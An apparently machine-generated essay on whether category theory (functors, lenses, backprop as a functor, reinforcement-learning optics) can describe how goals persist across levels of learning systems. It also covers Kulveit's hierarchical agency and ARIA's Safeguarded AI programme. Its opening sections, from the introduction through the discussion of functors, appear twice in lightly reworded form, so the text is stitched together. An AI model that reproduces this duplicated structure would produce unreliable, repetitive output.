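# Can category theory describe how goals persist across the levels of a learning system?

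## The question, and the mathematics needed to ask it

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies composition, meaning how processes combine when one follows another or when two run side by side, and which of their properties carry over to the combination. Mathematicians introduced it in 1945 to describe the relationships between mathematical objects formally. Since 2011, more than 100 mathematicians have taken it up to model real-world systems such as databases and disease outbreaks, according to Wolchover's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Quanta Magazine, March 2026). Some of them, along with some AI safety researchers, hope to apply it to a harder subject, the goals of systems that learn.

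A learning system is one whose behaviour changes with data, and the standard example is a neural network. Take a network that plays chess. An observer can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it aims to win. It is much less clear whether any one layer of the network aims at anything, whether a program built around the network has the same aim, or whether the aim will persist through another month of training. People settle such questions informally for companies and their departments. To settle them mathematically, we need a definition of a goal that makes sense at each level and a rule for getting from one level to another.

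### Three meanings of "level"

The word "level" covers three different relations, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

A part-whole level is a place in a hierarchy where components combine into a larger system. A layer is part of the chess network. The network may be part of a playing program, which also contains a search procedure that tries out continuations and uses the network to score them. The layer, the network and the program could each, in principle, have a goal that the others lack.

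Levels of description are finer or coarser accounts of the same system. A fine account of the chess network lists its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A coarser one describes the network as keeping track of whether its king is in danger.

A stage of learning is the system at a given time, before or after an update to its parameters or structure. For example, after a night of further training, a network may have the same wiring but different weights.

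These are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity that tracks king safety. This finding describes the network's activity, but it doesn't show that some part of the network has the goal of protecting the king, or that the pattern will persist.

### Four questions for any framework

Many formalisms claim to connect levels. Four questions help to compare them.

1. Are the goals at each level the same kind of object? If a department's goal is a ranking of outcomes and the company's goal is a legal document, no equation can state that the two agree.
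2. Can the whole's goal be computed from the parts' goals and the way the parts connect? If not, one would like to know what else the computation needs.
3. Does the goal survive learning and reorganisation, meaning changes to the weights and also the addition, removal or rewiring of parts?
4. Can anyone check the answer on a trained network? A definition is of limited use if applying it takes information that nobody can extract from the weights.

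A framework can do well on one of these by doing badly on another. For example, if a "goal" can be any mathematical object, then goals at every level are trivially of the same kind, and there is nothing left to check.

The first two questions come largely from Jan Kulveit, co-founder and principal investigator of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (Filan, 2024, *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) starts by observing that agents often consist of other agents, as states consist of citizens and corporations of departments. Kulveit calls the larger agent a superagent and its members subagents. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Kulveit treats a collection as a superagent, rather than just a crowd, if it is useful to model it as an agent with beliefs and aims. Kulveit concedes that this is a working rule and not a satisfactory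 answer. A superagent need not be stronger than its subagents. A reply to the post gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has rather little agency.

Kulveit then argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for such systems, and sets three requirements for one. Objects at different levels must be of the same type. The formalism must be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between layers and cases where the superagent gains agency in ways that reduce the subagents' agency. The objects must also be agents, in the sense that they somehow represent intentions.

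Kulveit's example of a theory that fails on the first count is one in which agents vote and the outcome is a "contract", which is not an agent. The classic voting paradox shows how easily this happens. In it, one committee member ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The committee's preferences form a cycle rather than a ranking, so if a goal is defined as a ranking, each member has a goal but the committee does not.

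The requirement about intentions is more restrictive than it may seem. Kulveit praises Cartesian Frames, a formalism by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, as a step in roughly the right direction, but finds it better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. Kulveit also wants to express goals that one level has concerning another, such as a corporation's wish for more loyal employees. The post is an edited conversation with the language model Claude, and category theory comes up in it once, when Claude says it offers consistent types across levels but wonders whether it abstracts away too much of the intentional content. Kulveit replies by mentioning public choice theory and active inference (a theory that treats both perception and action as the updating of beliefs), but not category theory. Kulveit neither endorses nor rejects Claude's worry, but it is a fair one and applies to almost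 everything that follows.

One commenter doubted the whole project because economists, political scientists and psychologists use mathematics for pieces of the complex systems they study but rarely rely on it for the overall analysis. The reply was that alignment differs because people may have to specify how an AI system's values should evolve, and a mathematical specification would hold up better as the system grows more intelligent. That would make such a theory useful, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

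A series of posts by mrcbarbier on the forum LessWrong raises a more general doubt, that we lack the right mathematics for explaining things by their function, role or purpose. *Telic intuitions across the sciences* (2022) observes that scientists outside physics and chemistry constantly give such explanations, nearly always in words. The companion post *What should a telic science look like?* argues that the right mathematics is missing, with grammar as a partial exception. One can explain a thing by its components, by the context that selects for it, or by its history, and only explanation by components has a mathematical language of its own.

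The post then proposes that the missing mathematics should describe roles. A role is a relationship between a constraint on the whole and a constraint on a part. For example, the body must stay alive, so the heart must move blood. We can study an element's role by removing the element and seeing how the system fails, or by substituting another and seeing whether the system still works, as a body does for a time when a pump replaces the heart. Elements that can replace one another form a class that can fill the same role, but only relative to a context, since a metal pump keeps working at temperatures that would destroy a heart.

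Researchers can run both tests on a trained network by switching off a component or swapping it for another, so roles can be checked reasonably well. Roles are less good at capturing intention, because a heart has a role in the body without aiming at anything, and the same may be true of a component whose removal ruins a network's chess play.

### Categories, functors and lenses

Category theorists also care about what a thing does in context and ignore what it consists of. The mathematician Tom Leinster told Wolchover that a black king in chess could just as well be a saltshaker, because what matters is how it moves, what it can capture and what can check it.

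A category is a collection of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Composition is associative, so the grouping of arrows in a chain doesn't matter, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. In Wolchover's example, the objects are legal chess positions and the arrows are moves. Strictly, the arrows should be sequences of moves, because two moves in a row don't make a single move. The identity arrow for each position is then the empty sequence.

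A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition. Preserving composition means that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f), where g∘f means "f, then g". For example, one functor sends each chess position to the number of pieces on the board. Its target category has the numbers 2 to 32 as objects, with exactly one arrow from m to n whenever n is no larger than m. Play never adds pieces, so every sequence of moves maps to an arrow. If one stretch of play takes the count from 32 to 30 and the next takes it from 30 to 27, the two arrows compose to the arrow from 32 to 27, the same arrow one gets from the start and end alone. This functor gives a coarser description of the game that omits a great deal, including who is winning.

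A natural transformation compares two functors, F and G, that have the same source and the same target. For each object X of the source, it supplies an arrow from F(X) to G(X). For every arrow from X to Y, applying F's version of that arrow and then crossing over to G must give the same result as crossing over first and then applying G's version. Reversing a list is an example. Suppose the list is "Zoe, Abigail" and the function takes a name to its length. Reversing the list and then taking lengths gives 7, 3, and so does taking lengths and then reversing. Sorting fails this test because alphabetical order followed by lengths gives 7, 3, while lengths followed by numerical order gives 3, 7. Reversal works because it does not depend on what the entries are. Natural transformations are attractive for studying learning systems because, if one functor records what each component does before training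 and another what it does afterwards, a natural transformation translates between the two component by component, in a way that is consistent with how the components are connected.

Systems also have parts that run in parallel, and for these one needs a monoidal category, which adds a way to place objects and arrows side by side, written ⊗. If f doubles a number and g reverses a word, then f⊗g takes the pair (3, "cat") to (6, "tac"). The main law concerns two-step processes. Running both steps on the left and both on the right, and then pairing the results, must agree with running the two first steps together and then the two second steps together. The mathematical physicist John Baez gave the motivation in a 2021 lecture, which Hirsh, in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, reports. A Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, gets one input and then runs by itself. A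 cell phone receives inputs and produces outputs all the time, and Baez counts organisms and intelligences as open systems of the same kind.

Learning and goals both seem to need feedback, and nothing so far carries it. A lens is a pair of functions, one forward and one backward. The forward function takes an input x to an output f(x). The backward function takes x and feedback on the output, and returns feedback on the input. In an office database, for example, the forward function reads the address from an employee's record, and the backward function takes the old record and a corrected address and returns the corrected record.

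Lenses compose. For example, suppose the first lens triples its input and multiplies feedback by 3, and the second squares its input y and multiplies feedback by 2y. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 36. If feedback of 1 then enters at the output end, the second lens multiplies it by 12, because its input was 6, and the first lens multiplies the result by 3, which gives 36. Together the lenses compute 9x², whose slope at x = 2 is also 36. The composite lens has carried out the chain rule of calculus, which is the core of how neural networks learn. Open games, which are pieces of games that can be joined into larger ones, have the same two-way structure but pass back payoffs instead of slopes.

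### Why a functor is the natural candidate

Suppose that a functor G assigns a goal to every component of a system. Its defining equation is G(g∘f) = G(g)∘G(f). The left side is the goal of the joined system, and the right side combines the goals of the two parts using the target category's composition. If the equation holds, anyone who knows the parts' goals and how the parts connect can compute the whole's goal without examining the whole, so the answer to the second question is yes. All the values of G also belong to one category, so the goals are of one kind throughout. Functors can model the other two senses of "level" too: a functor from a detailed category to a coarse one can model a change of description, as with the piece counts, and a family of functors indexed by time can model learning.

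The equation can be too easy to satisfy. A functor that sends every object to a single object, and every arrow to that object's identity, preserves all composition but carries no information about the source category. Showing that a functor exists is therefore not enough to answer the question. The target category must have objects or arrows that can reasonably be called goals, and the functor must distinguish systems whose goals differ.

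The equation can also be too strict. Groups regularly end up with outcomes that no member wanted, and, as with the voting committee, the joined object may not even exist in the original category. Mathematicians have weaker notions for such cases. A lax functor, for example, replaces the equation with a one-way comparison, so facts about the parts may not give all the facts about the whole. I think the field's main technical issue is how much the equation can be weakened before "preserved" stops meaning anything.

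## The question, and the mathematics needed to ask it

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies composition, meaning how processes combine in sequence or in parallel and which of their properties carry over to the combination. Mathematicians introduced it in 1945 to give a formal account of the relationships between mathematical objects. Wolchover reports in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Quanta Magazine, March 2026) that more than 100 mathematicians have taken it up since 2011 to model real-world systems such as databases and disease outbreaks. Some of these applied category theorists, and some AI safety researchers, hope to use it on a harder subject, the goals of learning systems.

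A learning system is one whose behaviour changes with data, and the standard example is a neural network. An observer can predict the moves of a chess-playing network fairly well by assuming that it aims to win. It is much less clear whether any one layer of the network aims at anything, whether a program built around the network has the same aim, or whether the network will still aim to win after another month of training. People answer such questions informally when they talk about companies and their departments. Answering them mathematically requires a definition of a goal that makes sense at each level and a rule for getting from one level to another.

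### Three meanings of "level"

The word "level" covers three different relations, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

A part-whole level is a place in a hierarchy where components combine into a larger system. A layer is part of the chess network, which may itself be part of a playing program. The program also contains a search procedure that tries out continuations and uses the network to score them. The layer, the network and the program are different things, and each could in principle have a goal that the others lack.

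A level of description is an account of a system at a particular degree of detail. A detailed account of the chess network lists its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A coarser account describes the same network as keeping track of whether its king is in danger.

A stage of learning is the system at a given time, before or after an update to its parameters or structure. For example, a network that is trained further overnight may have the same wiring on Tuesday as on Monday but different weights.

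These are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity that tracks king safety. That is a finding about description. It doesn't show that any part of the network has the goal of protecting the king, or that the pattern will persist.

### Four questions for any framework

Several formalisms connect levels in one sense or another. Four questions help to compare them.

1. Are the goals at each level the same kind of object? If a department's goal is a ranking of outcomes and the company's goal is a legal document, no equation can state that the two agree.
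2. Can one compute the whole's goal from the parts' goals and the way the parts connect? If not, one would like to know what else the computation needs.
3. Does the goal survive learning and reorganisation, meaning changes to the weights and also the addition, removal or rewiring of parts?
4. Can anyone check the answer on a trained network? A definition is of limited use if applying it takes information that nobody can extract from the weights.

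A framework can do well on one of these by doing badly on another. If a "goal" can be any mathematical object, then goals at every level are trivially of the same kind, and there is nothing left to check.

The first two questions come largely from Jan Kulveit, co-founder and principal investigator of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (Filan, 2024, *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, starts from the observation that agents often consist of other agents, as states consist of citizens and corporations of departments. He calls the larger agent a superagent and its members subagents. He borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to distinguish a superagent from a mere crowd, which is whether it is useful to model the collection as an agent with beliefs and aims. Kulveit concedes that this is a working rule and not a satisfactory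 answer. A superagent also need not be stronger than its subagents. A reply beneath the post gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has rather little agency.

Kulveit then argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for such systems, and sets three requirements for one. Objects at different levels must be of the same type. The formalism must be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between layers and cases where the superagent gains agency as the subagents lose it. Finally, the objects must be agents, in the sense that they somehow represent intentions.

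Kulveit's example of a theory that fails on type is one in which agents vote and the outcome is a "contract", which is not an agent. The classic voting paradox shows how easily this happens. Suppose one member of a three-person committee ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle is not a ranking, so anyone who defines a goal as a ranking must conclude that the committee has no goal, even though each member has one.

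The requirement about intentions is more restrictive than it may appear. Kulveit considers Cartesian Frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant, a step in roughly the right direction, but better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. Kulveit also wants to express goals that one level has about another, such as a corporation's wish for more loyal employees. Category theory comes up once in the post, which is an edited conversation with the language model Claude. Claude says that category theory offers consistent types across levels but may abstract away too much of the intentional content. This concern is reasonable, though Kulveit neither endorses nor rejects it. Kulveit's next reply instead mentions public choice theory and active inference (a theory that treats both perception and action as the updating of beliefs).

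One commenter doubted the whole project, pointing out that economists, political scientists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of the complex systems they study but rarely rely on it for the overall analysis. The reply was that people may have to specify how an AI system's values should evolve, and that a mathematical specification would hold up better as intelligence grows. That is a reason to want the theory, but it isn't evidence that the theory exists.

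A series of LessWrong posts raises a more general doubt about whether we have the right mathematics for explaining things by their function, role or purpose. *Telic intuitions across the sciences* (mrcbarbier, 2022) observes that scientists outside physics and chemistry constantly give such explanations, nearly always in words. The companion post, *What should a telic science look like?*, says that we don't have the right mathematics for them, with grammar as a partial exception. One can explain a thing by zooming in on its components, zooming out to the context that selects for it, or looking back at its history, but only zooming in has its own mathematical language.

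The missing mathematics, on this view, should be about roles. A role is a relationship between a constraint on the whole and a constraint on a part. For example, the body must stay alive, so the heart must move blood. To find a part's role, we can delete the part and see how the system fails, or replace it and see whether the system still works, as a body does for a time when a pump replaces the heart. Successful replacements sort parts into classes that can fill the same role, but these classes depend on context, since a metal pump keeps working at temperatures that would destroy a heart.

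Researchers can run both tests on a trained network by switching off a component or swapping it for another, so they can check claims about roles reasonably well. Roles capture intention less well. A heart has a role in the body without aiming at anything, and the same may be true of a component whose removal ruins a network's chess play.

### Categories, functors and lenses

Category theorists, too, care about how a thing relates to other things and ignore what it is made of. The mathematician Tom Leinster told Wolchover that a black king in chess could just as well be a saltshaker, because what matters is how it moves, what it can capture and what can check it.

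A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Composition is associative, so the grouping of arrows in a chain doesn't matter, and every object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. In Wolchover's example, the objects are legal chess positions and the arrows are moves. Strictly, the arrows should be sequences of moves, because two moves in a row are not a single move. The identity arrow for each position is then the empty sequence.

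A functor F is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition. Preserving composition means that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f), where g∘f means "f, then g". For example, chess positions and the sequences of moves between them form a category, and one functor maps each position to the number of pieces on the board. The target category has the numbers 2 to 32 as its objects, with exactly one arrow from m to n whenever n is no larger than m. Moves never add pieces, so every sequence of moves maps to an arrow. If one sequence takes the count from 32 to 30 and the next takes it from 30 to 27, their arrows compose to the arrow from 32 to 27, which is also the arrow for the combined sequence. This functor gives a coarser description of the game that omits a lot of information, including who is winning.

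A natural transformation compares two functors, F and G, that have the same source and the same target. For each object X of the source, it supplies an arrow from F(X) to G(X). For every arrow from X to Y, applying F's version of that arrow and then crossing to G must give the same result as crossing first and then applying G's version. Reversing a list is an example. Reversing the list "Zoe, Abigail" and then replacing each name with its length gives 7, 3, and so does taking the lengths first and then reversing. Sorting fails this test, because sorting the names alphabetically and then taking lengths gives 7, 3, while taking lengths and then sorting numerically gives 3, 7. Reversal works because it doesn't depend on what the entries are. Natural transformations are useful for learning systems because, if one functor records what each component does before training and another records what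 it does afterwards, a natural transformation translates between the two component by component, in a way that is consistent with how the components are connected.

Systems also have parts that run in parallel, and for these one needs a monoidal category, which adds a way to place objects and arrows side by side, written ⊗. If f doubles a number and g reverses a word, then f⊗g takes the pair (3, "cat") to (6, "tac"). The main law concerns two-step processes. Running both steps on the left and both on the right, and then pairing the results, must agree with running the two opening steps together and then the two closing steps together. The mathematical physicist John Baez gave the motivation in a 2021 lecture, which Hirsh, in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, reports. A Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, gets one input and then runs by itself. A cell phone receives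 inputs and produces outputs all the time, and Baez counts organisms and intelligences as open systems of the same kind.

Learning needs feedback, which none of these definitions includes. A lens is a pair of functions, one forward and one backward. The forward function takes an input x to an output f(x). The backward function takes x and feedback on the output, and returns feedback on the input. In an office database, for example, the forward function can read the address from an employee's record, and the backward function can take the old record and a corrected address and return the corrected record.

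Lenses compose. For example, if one lens triples its input and multiplies feedback by 3, and the next squares its input y and multiplies feedback by 2y, an input of 2 becomes 6 and then 36. When feedback of 1 arrives at the far end, the squaring lens multiplies it by 12, because its input was 6, and the tripling lens multiplies the result by 3, which gives 36. This equals the slope at x = 2 of 9x², the function the two lenses compute together. The lenses have carried out the chain rule of calculus, which is the core of how neural networks learn. Open games, which are pieces of games that can join into larger ones, have the same two-way structure, but they pass back payoffs instead of slopes.

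### Why a functor is the natural candidate

A functor G that assigns a goal to every component of a system must satisfy G(g∘f) = G(g)∘G(f). The left side is the goal of the joined system, and the right side combines the goals of the two parts using the target category's composition. If the equation holds, we can compute the goal of the whole from the goals of the parts and how the parts connect. All the values of G also belong to one category, so the goals are all of one kind. Functors also fit the other senses of "level". A functor from a detailed category to a coarse one can model a change of description, as with the piece counts, and a family of functors indexed by time can model learning.

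The equation can be too easy to satisfy. A functor that sends every object to a single object and every arrow to that object's identity preserves all composition but contains no information. Showing that a functor exists is therefore never enough to answer the question. The arrows of the target category must reasonably count as goals, and the functor must distinguish between systems whose goals differ.

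In other cases the equation is too strict. Groups often end up with outcomes that no member wanted, and the voting committee shows that the joined object may not exist in the original category. One weaker notion, the lax functor, replaces the equation with a one-way comparison, so facts about the parts may not account for everything that is true of the whole. Anyone who uses it must say how much of the goal the comparison still preserves.

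### How the two fields met

In May 2021, category theorists and AI safety researchers held an online summit called Finding the Right Abstractions. It grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute, a category theory institute in Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does foundational mathematical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe. The summit lasted six days and included lectures on modelling systems that change over time and on a category-theoretic description of an agent with desires and actions.

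Hirsh, a category theorist who served as the summit's recorder, noticed a gap in the conversations. A safety researcher would say that people need to control AI, and a category theorist would ask whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathized with the category theorists but, in most conversations, did not hear them go on to offer tools. Hirsh suggested another summit to test the abstractions.

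The organisers had also circulated a conversation between Jaan Tallinn and David Dalrymple about where category theory might help with AI safety. Dalrymple went on to run Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, called it the most important programme linking the two fields and listed nine of its category theory projects. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed six of the nine as active and three as closed.

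Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the programme's current plan in May 2026, which focuses on specification and checking. People and AI agents write a formal model of a system and its surroundings. A specification defines which behaviour is acceptable, for example by capping the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. A certificate is evidence that the system meets the specification, and ideally it is much easier to check than to find. Category theory is meant to provide a single language for combining differential equations, circuits, neural controllers and other kinds of model.

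The plan has changed a good deal since the launch in 2024. ARIA had meant to give £18 million to a non-profit for machine-learning work, but put the money into the mathematical tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities in question would probably arrive by default. By June 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical advisor, and ARIA had replaced a planned funding round on physical infrastructure with a focus on cybersecurity. As of early December 2026, ARIA was taking proposals on a rolling basis from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate partner then attacks the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

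In all of this, people supply the goal from outside as a specification and check the system's behaviour against it, so no one has to say what goals the AI system itself has. Baez made much the same point in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026), a thread on a category theory forum. He said the programme is "not exactly about 'AI alignment'", though it involves most people who work on both AI safety and category theory. In the same thread, Jonty Male said that researchers increasingly apply categorical tools to agents themselves in agent foundations, the field that looks for the right definitions of "agent" and "concept".

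## Learning as composition, and the modules that training produces

The tripling and squaring lenses of the last section passed slopes backward without changing anything. A learning system uses those slopes to change its weights. A theorem about how such systems compose has the form a theory of goals would need, G(g∘f) = G(g)∘G(f). But G assigns each component an update rule, and it isn't obvious that an update rule can stand in for a goal.

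### Gradient descent as a functor

A parametrised map is a function with an extra input, the parameters, which training can change. For example, a network layer takes weights p and an input a and returns I(p, a). Feeding one layer's output into another gives a larger parametrised map, whose parameters are the weights of both layers. Differentiable parametrised maps whose inputs, outputs and parameters are lists of real numbers form a category called Para.

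Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, asked whether learning algorithms compose in the same way. Suppose one algorithm learns functions from A to B and another learns functions from B to C. Each has an update rule, which takes the current parameters and a training pair (an input and a desired output) and returns new parameters. The joined system trains on pairs (a, c). The second algorithm can use c as its desired output and the first algorithm's output on a as its input. But the first algorithm has no desired output in B, so update rules alone don't compose.

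The missing ingredient is what Fong and colleagues call a request function. It takes a component's parameters, input and desired output, and returns a substitute input, which then serves as the desired output for the component before it. A learner therefore has four pieces: a parameter space, an implementation function I, an update function U and a request function r. Training two joined learners on (a, c) goes as follows. The first learner computes b from a. The second updates on (b, c) and uses the same pair to compute a request b′. The first then updates on (a, b′). Learners that compose by this rule form a category called Learn. (Strictly, learners that differ only in how they label their parameters count as the same arrow.)

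The theorem says that gradient descent is a functor from Para to Learn. Choose a step size ε and an error function e(x, y), where x is the actual output and y the desired one, and let E be the total error over all output coordinates. The functor keeps each implementation function and sets

U(p, a, b) = p − ε∇ₚE(p, a, b)

r(p, a, b) = fₐ(∇ₐE(p, a, b))

Here ∇ₚ and ∇ₐ give the slopes of the error with respect to the parameters and the input, and fₐ converts the input slopes into a substitute input. The conversion exists only if, for each fixed x, the derivative of e with respect to x is an invertible function of y. Squared error, ½(x − y)², qualifies, and the request is then a − ∇ₐE. Cross-entropy, a common error function for classifiers, doesn't quite qualify, because its derivative is undefined at 0 and 1.

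The functor preserves composition in sequence and side by side, so joining two parametrised maps and then applying gradient descent gives the same learner as applying gradient descent to each and then joining the results. One can therefore train a network by computing local training data for each part, which need not be a layer, and updating each part separately.

A later version of the theorem uses lenses directly. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) develops the framework set out in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021). A functor R turns each differentiable map into a lens that passes slopes back, like the tripling and squaring lenses. Applied to parametrised maps, R gives parametrised lenses, which take in weights and return slopes for them. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and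 colleagues (2021) write this as a functor from Para(Smooth) to Para(Optic(Smooth)). Here Smooth is the category of smooth maps, and an optic is a generalised lens that makes explicit the memory kept between the forward and backward passes. Because R is a functor, a composite lens's backward pass is the reverse derivative of its forward pass (*Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, 2024). This version passes slopes back without converting them, so it doesn't need the invertibility condition and handles cross-entropy without special treatment.

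The rest of the training procedure can be described in the same way. A loss function is a parametrised lens that takes the network's output, with the desired output as its parameter. The learning rate is a lens that closes off the far end and turns the loss into the first piece of feedback. An optimiser such as Adam attaches to the parameter wire, where it receives slopes and returns new weights. Cruttwell and colleagues built a Python library based on this approach and trained an image classifier on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier matched the accuracy of an equivalent model in Keras, a standard deep learning framework.

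### What a module receives

A chain of two modules illustrates what this implies for goals. Module 1 computes y = w₁x and module 2 computes z = w₂y. The loss is ½(z − t)², where t is the desired output. We fix x = 1 and w₁ = 2 and compare two settings for the rest of the system, w₂ and t.

| | w₂ = 3, t = 5 | w₂ = −3, t = −7 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1's output, y | 2 | 2 |
| Final output, z | 6 | −6 |
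| Error, z − t | 1 | 1 |
| Signal back to module 1, w₂(z − t) | 3 | −3 |
| w₁ after a step of size 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Module 1 has the same weight, input and output in both columns, and the final error is also the same. Yet training lowers the module's output in one column and raises it in the other. The direction depends on the demand the module receives, which varies with its context, so the module has no fixed goal of its own.

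The request functions show the same result in different units. With squared error, module 2's request is y − w₂(z − t), which is −1 in the left column and 5 in the right. Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would reduce the error, but the correction may have the wrong size even though its direction is right. If module 1 output −1, the final output would be −3, and the loss would rise from 0.5 to 32.

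If the final loss is treated as a function of y, the value of y that minimizes it could serve as a goal for module 1, but the module's surroundings set this target, and it moves as they learn. Capucci and colleagues call such a function a "local" loss for each layer. The best value of y is 5/3 in the left column and 7/3 in the right. The training step that changes w₁ also changes w₂ from 3 to 2.8, which moves the best y in the left column to about 1.79.

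Alternatively, one could say that module 1 always has the goal of matching whatever target arrives. That is true of every module in every network that learns this way, so it can't distinguish systems with different goals.

In Fong and colleagues' account, the error function belongs to the functor, and the category Learn "sees none of this structure". A learner in Learn may have any update function, including one that makes its performance worse, and the definition doesn't require learners to converge. So the functor passes the test of computing the whole from the parts, but the arrows of its target category aren't goals. Capucci and colleagues likewise remark in a footnote that whether a system has agency depends on how one models it.

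How one divides a system also matters more to the theorem than it may appear. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the chain computes 6x, and so does a single module with weight 6. After one step of size 0.1 towards t = 5, the single module has weight 5.9, while the chain's weights become 1.7 and 2.8, whose product is 4.76. The two systems start out computing the same function but learn differently, so one can't predict how a network will change from that function alone.

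Fong and colleagues give one definition that bears on reorganisation. A map from one learner to another is a translation of parameters that preserves outputs and requests, and updating before translating must give the same result as updating afterwards. They suggest that such maps could describe adding neurons or layers to a network. These conditions are hard to meet. Adding a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero leaves the output unchanged, but the next gradient step will usually move that weight away from zero, and from then on the larger network learns differently from the smaller one.

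### Rewards in place of slopes

In reinforcement learning the feedback is reward instead of error. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and keeps a value function that estimates the long-run reward from each state. The standard way to improve the estimate is to look one step ahead. The new value of a state is the immediate reward r plus γ times the old estimate for the next state, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (If chance is involved, one takes the average.)

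*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) represents this step as an optic. The forward part takes a state to the next state, and the backward part takes the next state's value v to r + γv. Attaching the current value function to the far end of the optic produces the improved value function. Suppose two steps give rewards of 1 and then 2, γ is ½, and the final state's estimated value is 4. The later step passes back 2 + ½·4 = 4, and the earlier one passes back 1 + ½·4 = 3. If the final estimate is −4 instead, the later step passes back 0 and the earlier one passes back 1. The earlier step's reward is the same in both cases, but its value changes because it depends on what follows.

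The full construction uses parametrised optics twice. The value update becomes the backward pass of a larger optic, which represents the agent's model and interacts with the environment. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto recover several families of algorithms as extreme cases. Dynamic programming looks ahead using a perfect model of the environment, Monte Carlo methods average over complete sampled runs, and temporal-difference methods combine sampled rewards with existing estimates. The construction also covers deep reinforcement learning.

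This brings the mathematics somewhat closer to goals, because a discounted sum of rewards is a goal in the ordinary sense. But the environment supplies the rewards, and the optics only carry them back. The values can also describe a policy that the agent isn't following. In Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method, the agent may act partly at random to explore, but it updates its values as if it will next take the action with the highest estimated value.

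### Do stacked functors give stacked goals?

Mguni (2025), in *High-Order Deep Meta-Learning with Category-Theoretic Interpretation*, makes a much larger claim for functors. The paper describes a hierarchy in which a learner solves tasks, a meta-learner improves the learner, a meta-meta-learner improves the meta-learner, and so on. Higher levels also generate artificial tasks that expose weaknesses in the lower ones. Mguni claims that each level is a functor and that the whole hierarchy is their composite. If this were true, it might help explain how an objective at one level constrains the objectives at the others.

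The paper asserts the functor laws but doesn't prove them, and it reports no experiments. It is also inconsistent about what a meta-learner is, describing it in different passages as a functor from tasks to base learners, a natural transformation between two learners, and a functor from the category of learners to itself. One formula composes L₁ through L_K, where L₁ maps level-0 tasks to level-0 models and L₂ maps level-1 tasks to level-1 models. L₁ and L₂ can be composed only if level-0 models are the same as level-1 tasks, which the paper never states.

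The laws would be substantive if someone established them. Mguni's arrows between tasks include shifts of domain, and the arrows between models include fine-tuning. Preserving composition would mean that adapting a model from photographs to sketches and then to cartoons changes it in the same way as adapting it directly from photographs to cartoons. Networks trained by gradient descent usually depend on the order of their training, so this may not hold.

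Even if the laws held, they would imply nothing about objectives, because Mguni stipulates the loss at each level. The usual loss adds the performance of the level below to a penalty on artificial tasks. The task generator is instead rewarded for finding tasks on which the base learner does badly, so its objective partly opposes the base learner's. This may well be good for training, but it also means that two levels of one hierarchy can have conflicting objectives without any change in the categorical diagram.

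### Is it only a new description?

Engineers used backpropagation for decades before anyone described it as a functor, and the theorem that it is one doesn't make any network train better. Fong and colleagues write that the proof "amounts to observing that the chain rule is functorial". Matching Keras shows that the lens description is correct, but not that anyone needs it.

*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) gives the best reply, presenting categorical deep learning as a theory of all architectures. Gavranović and colleagues observe that people describe a network either by the constraints it should satisfy or by the operations that implement it. Existing frameworks handle one or the other, and they want a single theory that gets from constraints to implementations.

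A small case shows how a constraint can determine an implementation. Take an image of two pixels and a linear layer with four weights, and require that swapping the pixels before the layer has the same effect as swapping them afterwards. The weight matrix must then have rows (a, b) and (b, a), which leaves only two free weights. Geometric deep learning, an approach based on symmetry groups, already derives convolutional layers from such constraints. Gavranović and colleagues replace the group with a more general algebraic structure, a monad, and treat the layers that respect it as maps between the monad's algebras. Related definitions cover lists and trees, and lead to recurrent networks. This goes beyond groups, which can't represent the many steps in ordinary algorithms that can't be undone, because every group operation is reversible.

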